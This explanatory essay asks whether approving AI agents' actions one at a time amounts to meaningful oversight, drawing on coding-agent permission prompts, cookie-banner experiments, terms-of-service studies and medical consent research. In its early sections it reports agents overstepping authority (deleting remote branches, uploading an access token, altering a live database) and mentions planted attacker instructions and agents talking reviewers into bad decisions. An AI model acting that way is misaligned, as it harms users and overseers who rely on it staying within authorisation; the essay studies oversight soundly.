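# Does approving many small AI decisions amount to meaningful human oversight?

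## How people approve an AI system's actions one at a time

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or editing files. Many agents stop before an action and ask a person to allow or deny it. This request is called a permission prompt, and oversight in which a person decides on each action separately is called per-step approval. Developers and lawmakers often describe this as keeping humans in control or "in the loop". An observer may find it hard to tell whether the person is reading each prompt carefully or pressing the same key every time.

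A programmer might ask Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a fault in a website's checkout page. The agent first looks through the project's files. Nobody has to approve this, because a set of read-only commands, listed in Anthropic's documentation, runs without a prompt. Next the agent proposes to run the project's tests. In Manual mode, the software holds the command back and shows a prompt. The documentation's example prompt has a title ("Bash command", Bash being a program that takes typed instructions), a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), and the question "Do you want to proceed?"

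The programmer has four possible answers. "Yes" runs the command and returns the output to the agent, which picks its next step. "No" ends the agent's turn unless the programmer types a reason, in which case the agent receives the reason and carries on working. The third answer allows the command and creates a standing rule that allows later commands that begin the same way, including in future sessions on that project. The fourth allows the command and hands later decisions to an automatic reviewer, a model or program that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. The program around the model enforces these answers. Written instructions to the model affect what it attempts, but they don't change what the program lets through.

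Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for approval under different conditions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it works freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off area that normally includes the current project and excludes the network. It asks before editing files outside that area, going online or using a tool labeled "destructive". In a snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have stopped for a person's approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). So "approving every step" is usually a loose description, because someone has already decided which steps need approval.

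By default, Claude Code no longer has users approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August new sessions on most paid plans would start with the automatic reviewer, and Anthropic's *permission modes* page now lists this as the default for terminal sessions on every plan. Users can still switch to manual mode with one keypress, and Codex sends its requests to the user by default.

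### Why the software asks first, and asks briefly

The system asks for approval before it acts because some actions cannot be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can restore that copy. But Anthropic's *best practices* guide warns that these copies don't include changes made by shell commands. Rewinding the session won't bring back a database that a command has deleted.

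Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, gives examples from the company's internal log of agents sometimes trying things of this kind. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was pursuing the user's goal but went past what the user had authorised. The post says an agent may also misjudge what its action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not then see this last cause in practice. One attraction of a permission prompt is that refusing blocks the action whatever the cause,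 so the person doesn't have to work out which one applies.

Approval prompts are a middle option between two others that developers had. A strict sandbox is safer, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and many useful tasks need network access. Turning off all checks takes no effort but gives no protection. Prompts need almost no setup and still let the agent do anything its user approves.

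Approving actions one at a time takes up the user's time. A large task stops whenever the agent needs an answer, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes reviewing every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. Anthropic puts the number of such decisions at dozens or hundreds a day for one developer. At that volume, prompts that took two minutes each could fill the working day, which is why they offer a single line of description and need only a single keystroke. Frequent interruptions can also make users less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions or write very broad standing rules. They say a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which is close to allowing anything. A slower, more demanding prompt could therefore reduce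 oversight if it led users to turn the prompts off.

### Actions, plans and finished work

A person can also approve a plan or a finished result. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and then proposes changes. The user can accept the plan and let the agent proceed, accept it but still approve each edit, or send it back for more work. Reviewing a result means looking at the completed changes, often as a "diff", which shows the lines added to and removed from a file.

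Reviewers see different information depending on whether they are approving a single action, a plan, or a finished result. An action prompt shows the exact command the agent will run next but very little about its purpose. A plan shows the purpose before anything has happened, though the agent may later depart from it. A finished result shows what the agent made, but by then any irreversible harm along the way has already occurred, and the diff may not record it. For example, if the agent emailed a customer list to the wrong address, the diff would not show it because no code changed.

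People also seem to respond differently to plans and permission prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence that people guard against danger better when they review plans. Users send a plan back to ask for a different design, so many of those rejections probably concern taste or scope. Most single commands are routine and give users little reason to reject them.

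Under per-step approval, an action also doesn't go ahead if nobody answers. Even in Manual mode runs with no user at the keyboard, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval, unless the user has arranged for approval in advance. A supervisor who can only interrupt can press Escape to stop Claude Code in the middle of an action, but they have to notice the problem and reach the key in time, and if they are away the agent carries on. This difference is the best structural argument for asking first, but it weakens once someone starts pressing Yes without looking, because the action then goes ahead after only a short wait.

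### What an approval needs in order to count as a check

An approval works as a check only if the person has relevant information, understands it, is paying attention, and has the time and freedom to refuse. A refusal also has to change what happens. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) put requirements like these into a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

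*Causal power* is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection" to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as real. Permission prompts give a person causal power over a single action, because the software enforces a refusal. The person's power over the whole task is less certain, because an agent that has received a refusal and a reason keeps working and may find another way to the same end.

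Lacking a meaningful choice may also affect how people see their own part in events. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These are self-reports, so they don't establish that overseers without a meaningful choice perform worse.

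*Epistemic access* means that the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They should know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about, though their knowledge needn't be perfect. Reading a command doesn't always provide this knowledge. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "test", so a programmer can read the entire approval prompt and still not know what will run unless they know what that file contains. The agent's one-line description of the command helps only if it is accurate. Anthropic removes these descriptions and the agent's other prose from what its automatic reviewer reads, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, but the human reviewer still sees the description beside the command.

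*Self-control*, in this technical sense, means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues treat attention as part of self-control. Their example is a job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, so the oversight fails however good the controls are. They list time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power, as when an override button works for only a split second. With a permission prompt, the time pressure comes mostly from the work stopping until somebody answers.

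*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to do the overseer's job, weighing risks against the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues discuss a recruiter who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfair selection, two duties that can conflict. A programmer using a coding agent faces a similar conflict. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user is trying to get a task done with the agent while also checking its actions for safety, and every refusal delays the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions likelier. That advice suits a professional overseer better than a programmer who did not choose to be one.

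Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague in the definition. They regard effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A glance may be enough for a command that formats text but far too little for one that moves money.

### The counterfactual test

The four conditions describe the position a person is in, but they don't settle whether the person used judgment in approving a particular request. The test is whether they would have refused if the request had been a bad one. A person rubber-stamps a request when they would have approved it whatever it was. Most requests are harmless, so a rubber-stamped approval is usually correct, even though the person did nothing to make it so.

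The approval rate, the share of all requests that people approve, is weak evidence of how carefully they review. Suppose that 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A flawless reviewer approves 998 of the 1,000, and someone who presses Yes without reading approves them all. Their approval rates are 99.8% and 100%, too close to tell apart in a week's data. The two reviewers differ clearly in their detection rate, the share of harmful requests they refuse, which is 100% for the first and zero for the second. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests refused, is also needed, because a person who refused everything would have a perfect detection rate but would stop the agent from doing any work.

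The answer also depends on the kind of bad request. A programmer might well stop a command to erase the entire disk but approve the deletion in another of Anthropic's examples. In that case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it set about deleting the shared copies on a server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The command wouldn't look alarming to someone who had just asked for a clean-up. So a person can catch crude dangers and still miss the plausible actions that go slightly too far, which are the kind that fill Anthropic's incident log.

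Ordinary records rarely contain enough harmful requests to measure how well overseers catch them. One way around this is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. An overseer who misses one would then take a break or be retrained.

### Three views of small decisions

Defenders of per-step approval hold that people make small judgments well. Someone who could never vouch for an entire program can still judge whether a particular file should be deleted, and can do so before the deletion happens. Larger schemes for supervising AI rest on a similar hope that people can oversee complex work if it is split into pieces.

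Critics answer that people stop making careful judgments when they are asked for many small ones. Anthropic's own guide says that by the tenth approval prompt the user is "just clicking through". Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, so their complaints about prompts deserve some caution. Mitchell and colleagues have no such product to defend in their paper and reach a similar conclusion, but they want more support for human reviewers, while the companies have moved towards automatic ones.

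A third view is that the quality of oversight depends on how designers limit and present approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues would reserve explicit checks for consequential steps, sometimes offering alternatives, and would group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Sterz and colleagues say that preselection, in which a tool picks out the cases that need human review, can improve epistemic access. A programmer who sees five requests a day, all about deletions or payments, might read every one. But any harmful action that the selection missed would run without anyone having seen it.

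## What cookie banners show about repeated consent

Web users were answering small, repeated requests for consent long before programmers began supervising AI agents. A cookie is a file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep people logged in, while others let advertisers track them from site to site. European Union law requires a site to get consent before it stores any cookie that isn't strictly necessary, and that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Sites usually ask with a cookie banner, a box with buttons such as "Accept all", "Reject all" and "Settings".

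A cookie banner, like a permission prompt, interrupts someone who came to do something else, and one click dismisses it. But a banner has no correct answer, whereas a permission prompt does. A person who doesn't mind tracking and accepts within two seconds has made no mistake, so a high acceptance rate is not evidence of carelessness, and researchers have no detection rate to measure. They can still measure how long people take, whether people think about the answer, and whether the answer changes with the design or frequency of the banners.

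The phrase "consent fatigue" combines three complaints: banners waste time, people stop thinking about their answers, and people who are asked too often give different answers. Someone with a settled preference might lose several minutes a week to banners without thinking about any of them, yet always make the choice they would have made after careful thought.

### Quick answers and habitual ones

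In an early large experiment on consent dialogs in general, *Trained to accept*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a dialog in 12 variants. Polite requests, and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. Consent rose the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal text that people must accept before using software. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that licence screens had trained people to accept blindly anything that looked similar. But they varied the dialog's appearance, not how many licence screens a person had already seen, so the role of habit is an inference. Some users may have thought they had to accept a dialog of that kind.

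In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. The median visitor who responded took 4 to 5 seconds on notices with at most an accept and a decline button, and 7 to 8 seconds on notices that listed categories of cookies or individual companies. Those times include the time taken to notice the box, so visitors spent even less time reading it. But a quick response doesn't prove that a visitor gave it no thought, because someone who has seen the same question many times may not need to read it again.

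Pre-ticked boxes give better evidence. Some visitors saw a list of cookie categories with every box ticked, and others saw the same list with the optional boxes empty. Among those who either accepted or declined everything, 84% accepted when the boxes started ticked and 0.2% when they started empty. In about 3 million records from 2,000 sites, which the banner supplier Cookiebot gave to Utz and colleagues, the figures were 99% and 6%. Visitors' views on tracking can't have differed that much between the groups. Most visitors seem to have submitted the list as they found it, which is close to the definition of rubber-stamping.

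When Utz and colleagues surveyed visitors about their reasons, 44 of the 61 who had clicked said the notice annoyed them and 13 said they had clicked out of habit. Only 110 people answered the survey, a tiny share of those invited, so these counts are only suggestive, but studies with larger samples had similar results. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* that half of the participants who explained why they had accepted cookies cited habit. For *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) had 228 people look at eight mock news sites and later rate how much they had thought about each banner, and the average was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most participants agreed to every request, even though the banners mentioned no benefit from agreeing.

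Graßl and colleagues also asked people how much control each banner gave them over their data. Participants reported more control when the refusal option was behind an extra menu, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence that a consent procedure gives people control.

### Designs that change the answer, and the next one

Bielova and colleagues ran their experiment with 3,947 people in France, in partnership with the French data protection authority. Each participant visited three invented shopping sites to look up a fact about a product, such as its colour, and had to answer a cookie banner on each. On the first two sites, each participant saw one of six banner designs. On the third, everyone saw a neutral banner with identical accept and decline buttons.

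Among people who saw a neutral banner on the first site, 17% refused cookies or customised their choice. That share fell to 4% when refusing required opening a second screen. Bielova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 40 people in the United States in which the same change raised acceptance by 23 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is well supported even if its size varies. Highlighting the accept button made no detectable difference. Highlighting the decline button doubled the share who refused or customised to 34%, and relabelling the buttons "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked" raised it to 47%.

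In the same experiment, 31% of participants said they weren't comfortable sharing their data in any way. If they meant it, many of them accepted something they didn't want when shown a neutral banner. But what people say about privacy is an unreliable standard, and the word "tracked" itself encourages people to refuse.

The answers on the third site bear more directly on repetition, because every participant saw the same neutral banner there. Those who had seen only neutral banners refused or customised 19% of the time. The rate was 10% after two banners with no decline button on the first screen, and between 27% and 36% after two of the designs that favoured privacy. Two earlier requests were thus enough to shift the answer to a third in either direction. Bielova and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound, since the third banner followed within minutes. In this experiment, the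 shift depended on what the earlier banners had made easy or brought to mind, so the results don't show that repetition by itself makes people say yes.

### A week of randomised banners

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, studied the question during people's ordinary browsing. They had adults in the United States install a browser extension that showed the researchers' own banners, replacing a site's banner if it had one. When it could, the extension passed the user's choice on to the site, so the choices had real consequences. The 563 people in the main sample first visited 20 sites chosen by the researchers, then browsed as usual for a week. On each new site, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random.

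Even with the neutral design, which put settings, accept and reject on the first screen, participants accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% of the time in their own browsing. In the closing survey, 39% of those who had accepted cookies mentioned trust in the site as a reason, 22% convenience and 18% making the site work properly. Fewer than 4% of participants were unsure what cookies do. Farronato and colleagues take this as a sign that the choices were reasonably informed, which is a more favourable picture than the mock news sites gave.

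Removing the reject button from the first screen cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points from 24% on the assigned sites, and by 9.4 points from 14% in ordinary browsing. Removing the accept button had a larger effect, cutting acceptance in ordinary browsing by 43 points, mostly because people closed the banner instead of opening the settings menu, which typically took about four seconds longer. So many of the people who accepted on the neutral banner would not have done so if it had taken slightly more work. Changing the colour or order moved acceptance by less than 4 points.

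Participants closed the neutral banner without choosing 22% of the time in their own browsing, compared with 8% on the assigned sites. Most American sites collect the data when a user closes the banner, but 52.2% of participants believed that closing it rejected cookies, and only 21.7% believed that it accepted them. Farronato and colleagues estimate that people meant to reject cookies about 30% of the time, roughly twice the share of explicit rejections, if each closed banner is counted as the answer its user thought it gave. A permission prompt is safer in this respect because leaving it unanswered blocks the action.

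### Whether asking more often changes the answer

The same experiment directly tested the effect of banner frequency. During the week of ordinary browsing, 260 participants could see a banner at most once every 10 minutes and 303 at most once every 60 minutes. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%. If frequent requests wear people down, the first group should have accepted cookies more often or closed more banners without choosing.

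It did neither to any measurable degree. Acceptance was 0.9 points higher in the 10-minute group, rejection 0.5 points lower and closing 0.3 points lower, and chance could easily explain differences this small. This result counts against the claim that more prompts automatically mean more approvals, especially since participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, were browsing for their own purposes, and were measured by what they chose rather than by how tired they said they felt.

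The study could have missed a modest effect, because the 95% confidence interval for acceptance runs from about 6 points lower to 8 points higher. Farronato and colleagues note that the difference between 30% and 53% may be too small to reveal an effect. Participants visited about 53 sites on average during the week, so one group saw roughly four banners a day and the other about two. Everyone had also just answered about 20 banners in the first part of the study. An experiment with about four requests a day can't show what happens at the dozens or hundreds that Anthropic reports for developers.

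With each further day in the study, the share of banners that participants closed without choosing rose by about 1.7 percentage points, while acceptance and rejection both fell slightly. The study did not randomise time, and Farronato and colleagues think participants were probably losing interest in it. Fatigue is another possible explanation, but it would have led people to stop answering rather than to accept more often. Not answering has the same effect as accepting on a website that collects data by default, but not with a permission prompt.

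Farronato and colleagues also report finding no sign in pilot tests that seeing one design affected the answer to the next. That seems to conflict with the French experiment, where two earlier banners changed the third answer. The difference may be that the French participants saw the same design twice in a row, while the Americans saw a random mixture, which is less likely to form a habit.

As things stand, the evidence for thoughtless answers is strong and the evidence that frequency changes answers is weak. Both could be true. People who answer the first banner of the week without thinking have little thought left to lose by the thirtieth. If so, cutting the number of prompts by half might save time without making anyone more careful. (Why a repeated stimulus loses its hold on attention is a separate question, and the research on it comes mostly from security warnings.)

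### The price of the time, and a single choice

The time lost is easier to establish. In ordinary browsing, participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner. For someone who sees a banner on each of 53 sites a week, that is about six and a half minutes a week, worth roughly $4 at the average American wage of $36 an hour.

The obvious alternative is browser-level consent, where a person sets a preference once and the browser sends it to every site. This saves time, but the person can no longer treat a bank differently from a games site. To compare the gain with the loss, Farronato and colleagues built a statistical model of the choices people made in the experiment. It sorts users into acceptors (45%), who like sharing data or its benefits; rejectors (18%), who strongly dislike sharing; and discerners (37%), who mildly favour sharing and are more willing to customise. The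 model estimates how much each type values each option and how much an extra click puts them off. Farronato and colleagues converted these estimates into money by valuing the seconds an extra click takes at each participant's approximate hourly income.

The table gives Farronato and colleagues' estimates in dollars per user per week. Only the differences between rows are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

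| Arrangement | All users | Acceptors | Discerners | Rejectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual US banner: reject hidden, closing accepts | 2.03 | 2.69 | 3.43 | -2.63 |
| EU norm: neutral banner, closing rejects | 2.58 | 2.66 | 3.28 | 0.91 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | 3.63 | -0.12 |
| The same, and users know that closing accepts | 2.89 | 3.10 | 3.73 | 0.60 |
| One choice for the whole browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 7.01 | 5.03 |

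A single browser-level choice is worth $3.7 more per user per week than the best site-by-site banner, even when users understand that banner perfectly. Better banner design adds much less, about $0.6 over current American practice. Even people who would choose differently on different sites are better off with one setting, because they value the time saved more than the freedom to vary their answer. People would have to deal with each banner in 0.64 seconds for site-by-site consent to match the browser setting.

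These estimates assume that every site displays a banner, that nobody manipulates the design of the browser setting, and that nobody skips it. They also treat what people chose as what was good for them, apart from their mistakes about closing the banner. One passage describing the model swaps the shares of people with right and wrong beliefs. This is probably a writing error, but if it is also in the calculation, it would affect the banner rows. It would affect the main result less, because that comes mostly from the value of saved time. Evidence from outside the model also supports the browser setting. In the study, 62.4% of participants said they would prefer such a tool to answering site by site, while 13.4% preferred the banners. In the French experiment, 62% were willing to use one.

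The calculation favours a single choice partly because a wrong answer on any one site does little harm. The model includes nothing like the one request in a thousand that deletes a database. Replacing repeated approvals with a standing rule for an AI agent would also save time, but the value of the check it removes would depend on rare and very harmful cases, and cookie experiments provide no evidence about those.

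### The EU's attempt to replace the banner

Browser signals have failed before because companies could ignore them. More than 15 years ago, some browsers introduced "Do Not Track", a one-click setting that told sites the user didn't want to be tracked. The advertising industry disregarded it, as Dachwitz (2026) recounts in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Under a later German scheme for consent-management services, the government also left sites free to ignore the services' signals. In the United States, privacy laws in 12 states support a newer signal called Global Privacy Control, according to Farronato and colleagues.

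On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed making such signals binding as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Under the proposed Article 88b, sites would have had to respect machine-readable preferences sent by a browser, an operating system or a specialised program. The proposal exempted news media to protect their advertising income. As Dachwitz describes it, people would have managed their preferences for individual sites and software would have delivered the answers, with no blanket refusal of all tracking. That is less drastic than the American model's single choice, and it would save less time if people still had to make many of the decisions themselves.

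Germany, France and other governments opposed Article 88b in the Council, where the member states negotiate. Lobby groups for the tracking industry also opposed it. In June 2026, academics from universities across Europe published an open letter in its favour. Later that month, a leaked compromise text from the Cypriot presidency of the Council deleted the article. Nineteen digital-rights associations later urged lawmakers to keep the Commission's cookie proposal, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

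The Council kept the deletion in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the position removes both the browser-signal article and a companion article that would have moved the cookie rules into the EU's main data protection law. In their place, the Council lists six purposes for which sites would not need consent, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page a person is reading. A site would also have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again. The exemptions would remove some requests, and the waiting period would stop sites from asking repeatedly until they get a yes. But each site would still ask each visitor separately, so most of the lost time in the American estimates would remain.

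None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before talks with the Council can start, and it had not done so when Rijo reported on 25 October. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the Council's text gave no date for a vote. Earlier that month, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

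## What terms of service and medical consent forms show about understanding

Most people roughly understand what they are accepting or refusing on a cookie banner. With terms of service and medical consent forms, people agree to pages of detail, much of it factual. Researchers can therefore test what people understood as well as what they clicked, for example by asking patients whether a trial drug can cause bleeding.

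### Contracts that almost nobody opens

Software usually comes with a licence agreement, a contract that sets out what the buyer may do with the program and who bears the loss if it fails. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

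The working-paper version, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2009), covered 66 companies and counted anyone who kept the licence page open for at least a second as a reader. The median visitor who opened a retailer's licence stayed for 29 seconds, while the average licence ran to about 2,300 words, which takes 8 to 10 minutes to read. But the working paper left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout, so its shoppers had failed to look for a contract, which is a milder lapse than agreeing to one unread.

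In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" button. Everyone then had to pass through the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read. Participants spent a mean of 51 seconds and a median of 14 seconds on them. The terms said that NameDrop would share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and that users would hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

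About 2% detected the problem, but 7% refused, so at least 5% of participants must have refused for some other reason. The refusal rate alone would have overstated how careful the group was, although those who refused did spend an average of 90 seconds longer on the terms.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022). The terms required a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83% accepted. The researchers had told participants in the invitation that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so some may have skipped the terms because they felt little was at stake. Even so, they couldn't have known what they were accepting.

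### Why skipping the text can be reasonable

Reading every website's privacy policy would take an unreasonable amount of time. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, measured the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of 2,514 words, or ten minutes at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, with a plausible range of 181 to 304 hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its inputs produce 244.) The figures date from 2005 to 2008, so they are only a rough guide to the burden today.

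The benefit of reading is usually small. A buyer can't renegotiate the terms, most of the events they cover never happen, and courts refuse to enforce some of the worst clauses. Suppose reading a contract takes $5 worth of time, and one contract in 1,000 contains a clause that would cost the buyer $500. Reading then saves 50 cents on average. Shoppers seem to make a rough calculation like this, since Bakos and colleagues found them more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had less reason to trust the seller.

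If everyone reasons this way, nobody checks the contracts. Some economists and judges have argued that a few careful buyers are enough to protect the rest. Under this "informed minority" hypothesis, sellers who can't tell which buyers read the terms will offer everyone decent ones to avoid losing those who do.

Bakos and colleagues worked out how large that minority would have to be. They considered a program that sells for $100 and costs almost nothing to copy. Based on the price of support contracts, they estimated that better terms would cost the seller roughly a fifth of the price, or $20 a copy. With 1,000 buyers, a seller offering the better terms keeps $80,000. A seller offering worse terms keeps $100 from each buyer who stays, and so earns more unless at least 200 buyers read the terms and leave. In the data, one or two people per 1,000 read them. Shoppers weren't learning about licences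 elsewhere either. In 148,552 visits, three people opened a page about licence terms on a consumer or technology site.

Sellers may still behave decently for other reasons, such as their reputation. An earlier study of 647 licences found that some favoured the seller less than the law allowed. Not reading the terms therefore does less damage than the NameDrop clauses might suggest, but clicking "I agree" isn't what protects buyers.

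### Medical consent, where someone explains

Consent to join a clinical trial should be much better informed than consent to terms of service. Participants make a single important decision about their own bodies, and a professional is there to explain it. If lack of time and interest were the only obstacles to understanding, most participants should understand what they have agreed to.

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested participants' understanding. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that published their questionnaires, leaving out any that only asked people whether they felt informed. The table compares the pooled results from the larger review with the lowest and highest results from the smaller one.

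| What the participant should know | Pooled share who understood, 103 studies | Lowest and highest, 14 studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They may withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 63% to 100% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 54% to 96% |
| The trial has risks and side effects | 67.0% | 7% to 100% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | not reported |
| Chance decides who gets which treatment | 52.1% | 10% to 96% |

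Participants knew the rules of taking part better than they knew what might happen to them. About three quarters knew they could leave, but only about half could name a single risk. In one of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, all 50 cancer patients knew they had joined a research study, but only a fifth understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risk.

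The ranges are wide partly because the studies tested different patients and asked different questions. People did worse when they had to answer in their own words than when they picked from a list, and Tam and colleagues suspect that lists overstate understanding. The later the test, the fewer people could name a risk, so some had probably understood at the time and then forgotten. A standardised scenario can also give better results than a real trial. *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026) used one, and its participants in Romania averaged 6.81 out of 8, although nobody has established what score on that test is good enough.

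Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have reached its ceiling, that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that the data may be too thin to show a gain. (Anyone looking for newer figures should know that the journal PLoS ONE has published a *Retraction* (2025) of a 2024 meta-analysis on the same question.)

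Patients are also poor judges of how much they understand. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina, most of whom remembered reading the whole consent form. About 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when tested. In a Canadian study, a tenth of participants said they had been afraid to ask questions.

### Better forms and longer conversations

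The evidence on simpler forms is mixed. *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials* describes a study in which researchers shortened a form and cut its reading level from university to about seventh grade. Patients preferred the new version but understood the trial no better. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* cites other studies in which simplified forms improved comprehension. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compared, since two forms can differ in length, wording and layout at once.

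The clearest comparison comes from a trial that Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues published in March 2026, *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. They took a 21-page form that a drug company had used in a stroke-prevention study and rewrote it as a 14-page form and a 3-page form, both in much plainer language and with tables and timelines. They then gave each of 334 American adults one of the three forms at random and asked 14 questions about it, without letting them look back at the form.

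Readers of the 14-page form got 79% of the answers right, compared with 69% for the 3-page form and 66% for the longer original. The difference between the 3-page form and the original could easily be due to chance. On the drug's most common risk, 68% of those with the 14-page form answered correctly, compared with 57% for the 3-page form and 31% for the original. Plain wording can't explain why the 14-page form did better than the 3-page form, because both were written below sixth-grade level. The 3-page form probably left out details people needed, and its readers were the most likely to ask for more about the study's procedures.

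The participants were healthy volunteers imagining a decision, and they knew the researchers would test them, so patients in a real clinic may do better or worse. But the setting can't easily explain why 95% of participants across the three groups felt well informed or very well informed when the average score was 71%. Even among readers of the original form, who got a third of the answers wrong, 93% felt well informed.

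Longer discussions also seem to help. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions from randomised trials, including videos, rewritten forms, quizzes and extended discussions. Tam and colleagues, summarising the evidence on such interventions, report significant gains from better forms and extended discussions, but not from multimedia.

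In the "teach-back" method, the patient explains the plan in their own words and the professional corrects any mistakes. This tests understanding before the decision takes effect, which a signature can't do. Trials of consent to surgery and other procedures tend to support interactive methods like this one, but they measured understanding in too many different ways for anyone to pool the results, and nearly half had a high risk of bias.

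Better understanding may also change whether people consent. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review of 14 studies, in which people given more information and more time to reflect tended to consent less often. Some people who agree quickly might therefore have refused if they had known more.

### What a signature means

A patient can sign every page of a consent form correctly without knowing what will happen. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp explained this by distinguishing two senses of "informed consent". The first is *autonomous authorisation*, in which a person intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead, substantially understands the proposal and is not controlled by others. The second is *effective consent*, which satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. Either can occur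 without the other. A well-informed 15-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation but be too young for the hospital to accept the signature. An adult who signs in a daze may satisfy every rule without having autonomously authorised anything.

Contract law relies heavily on the second sense. American buyers have a duty to read, and the law treats them as giving "blanket assent" to reasonable terms whether they read them or not. Wilkinson Ryan (2023) reports that most people see consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms. But Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that unread fine print had a significant and harmful effect on how consumers responded when they discovered that a seller had deceived them.

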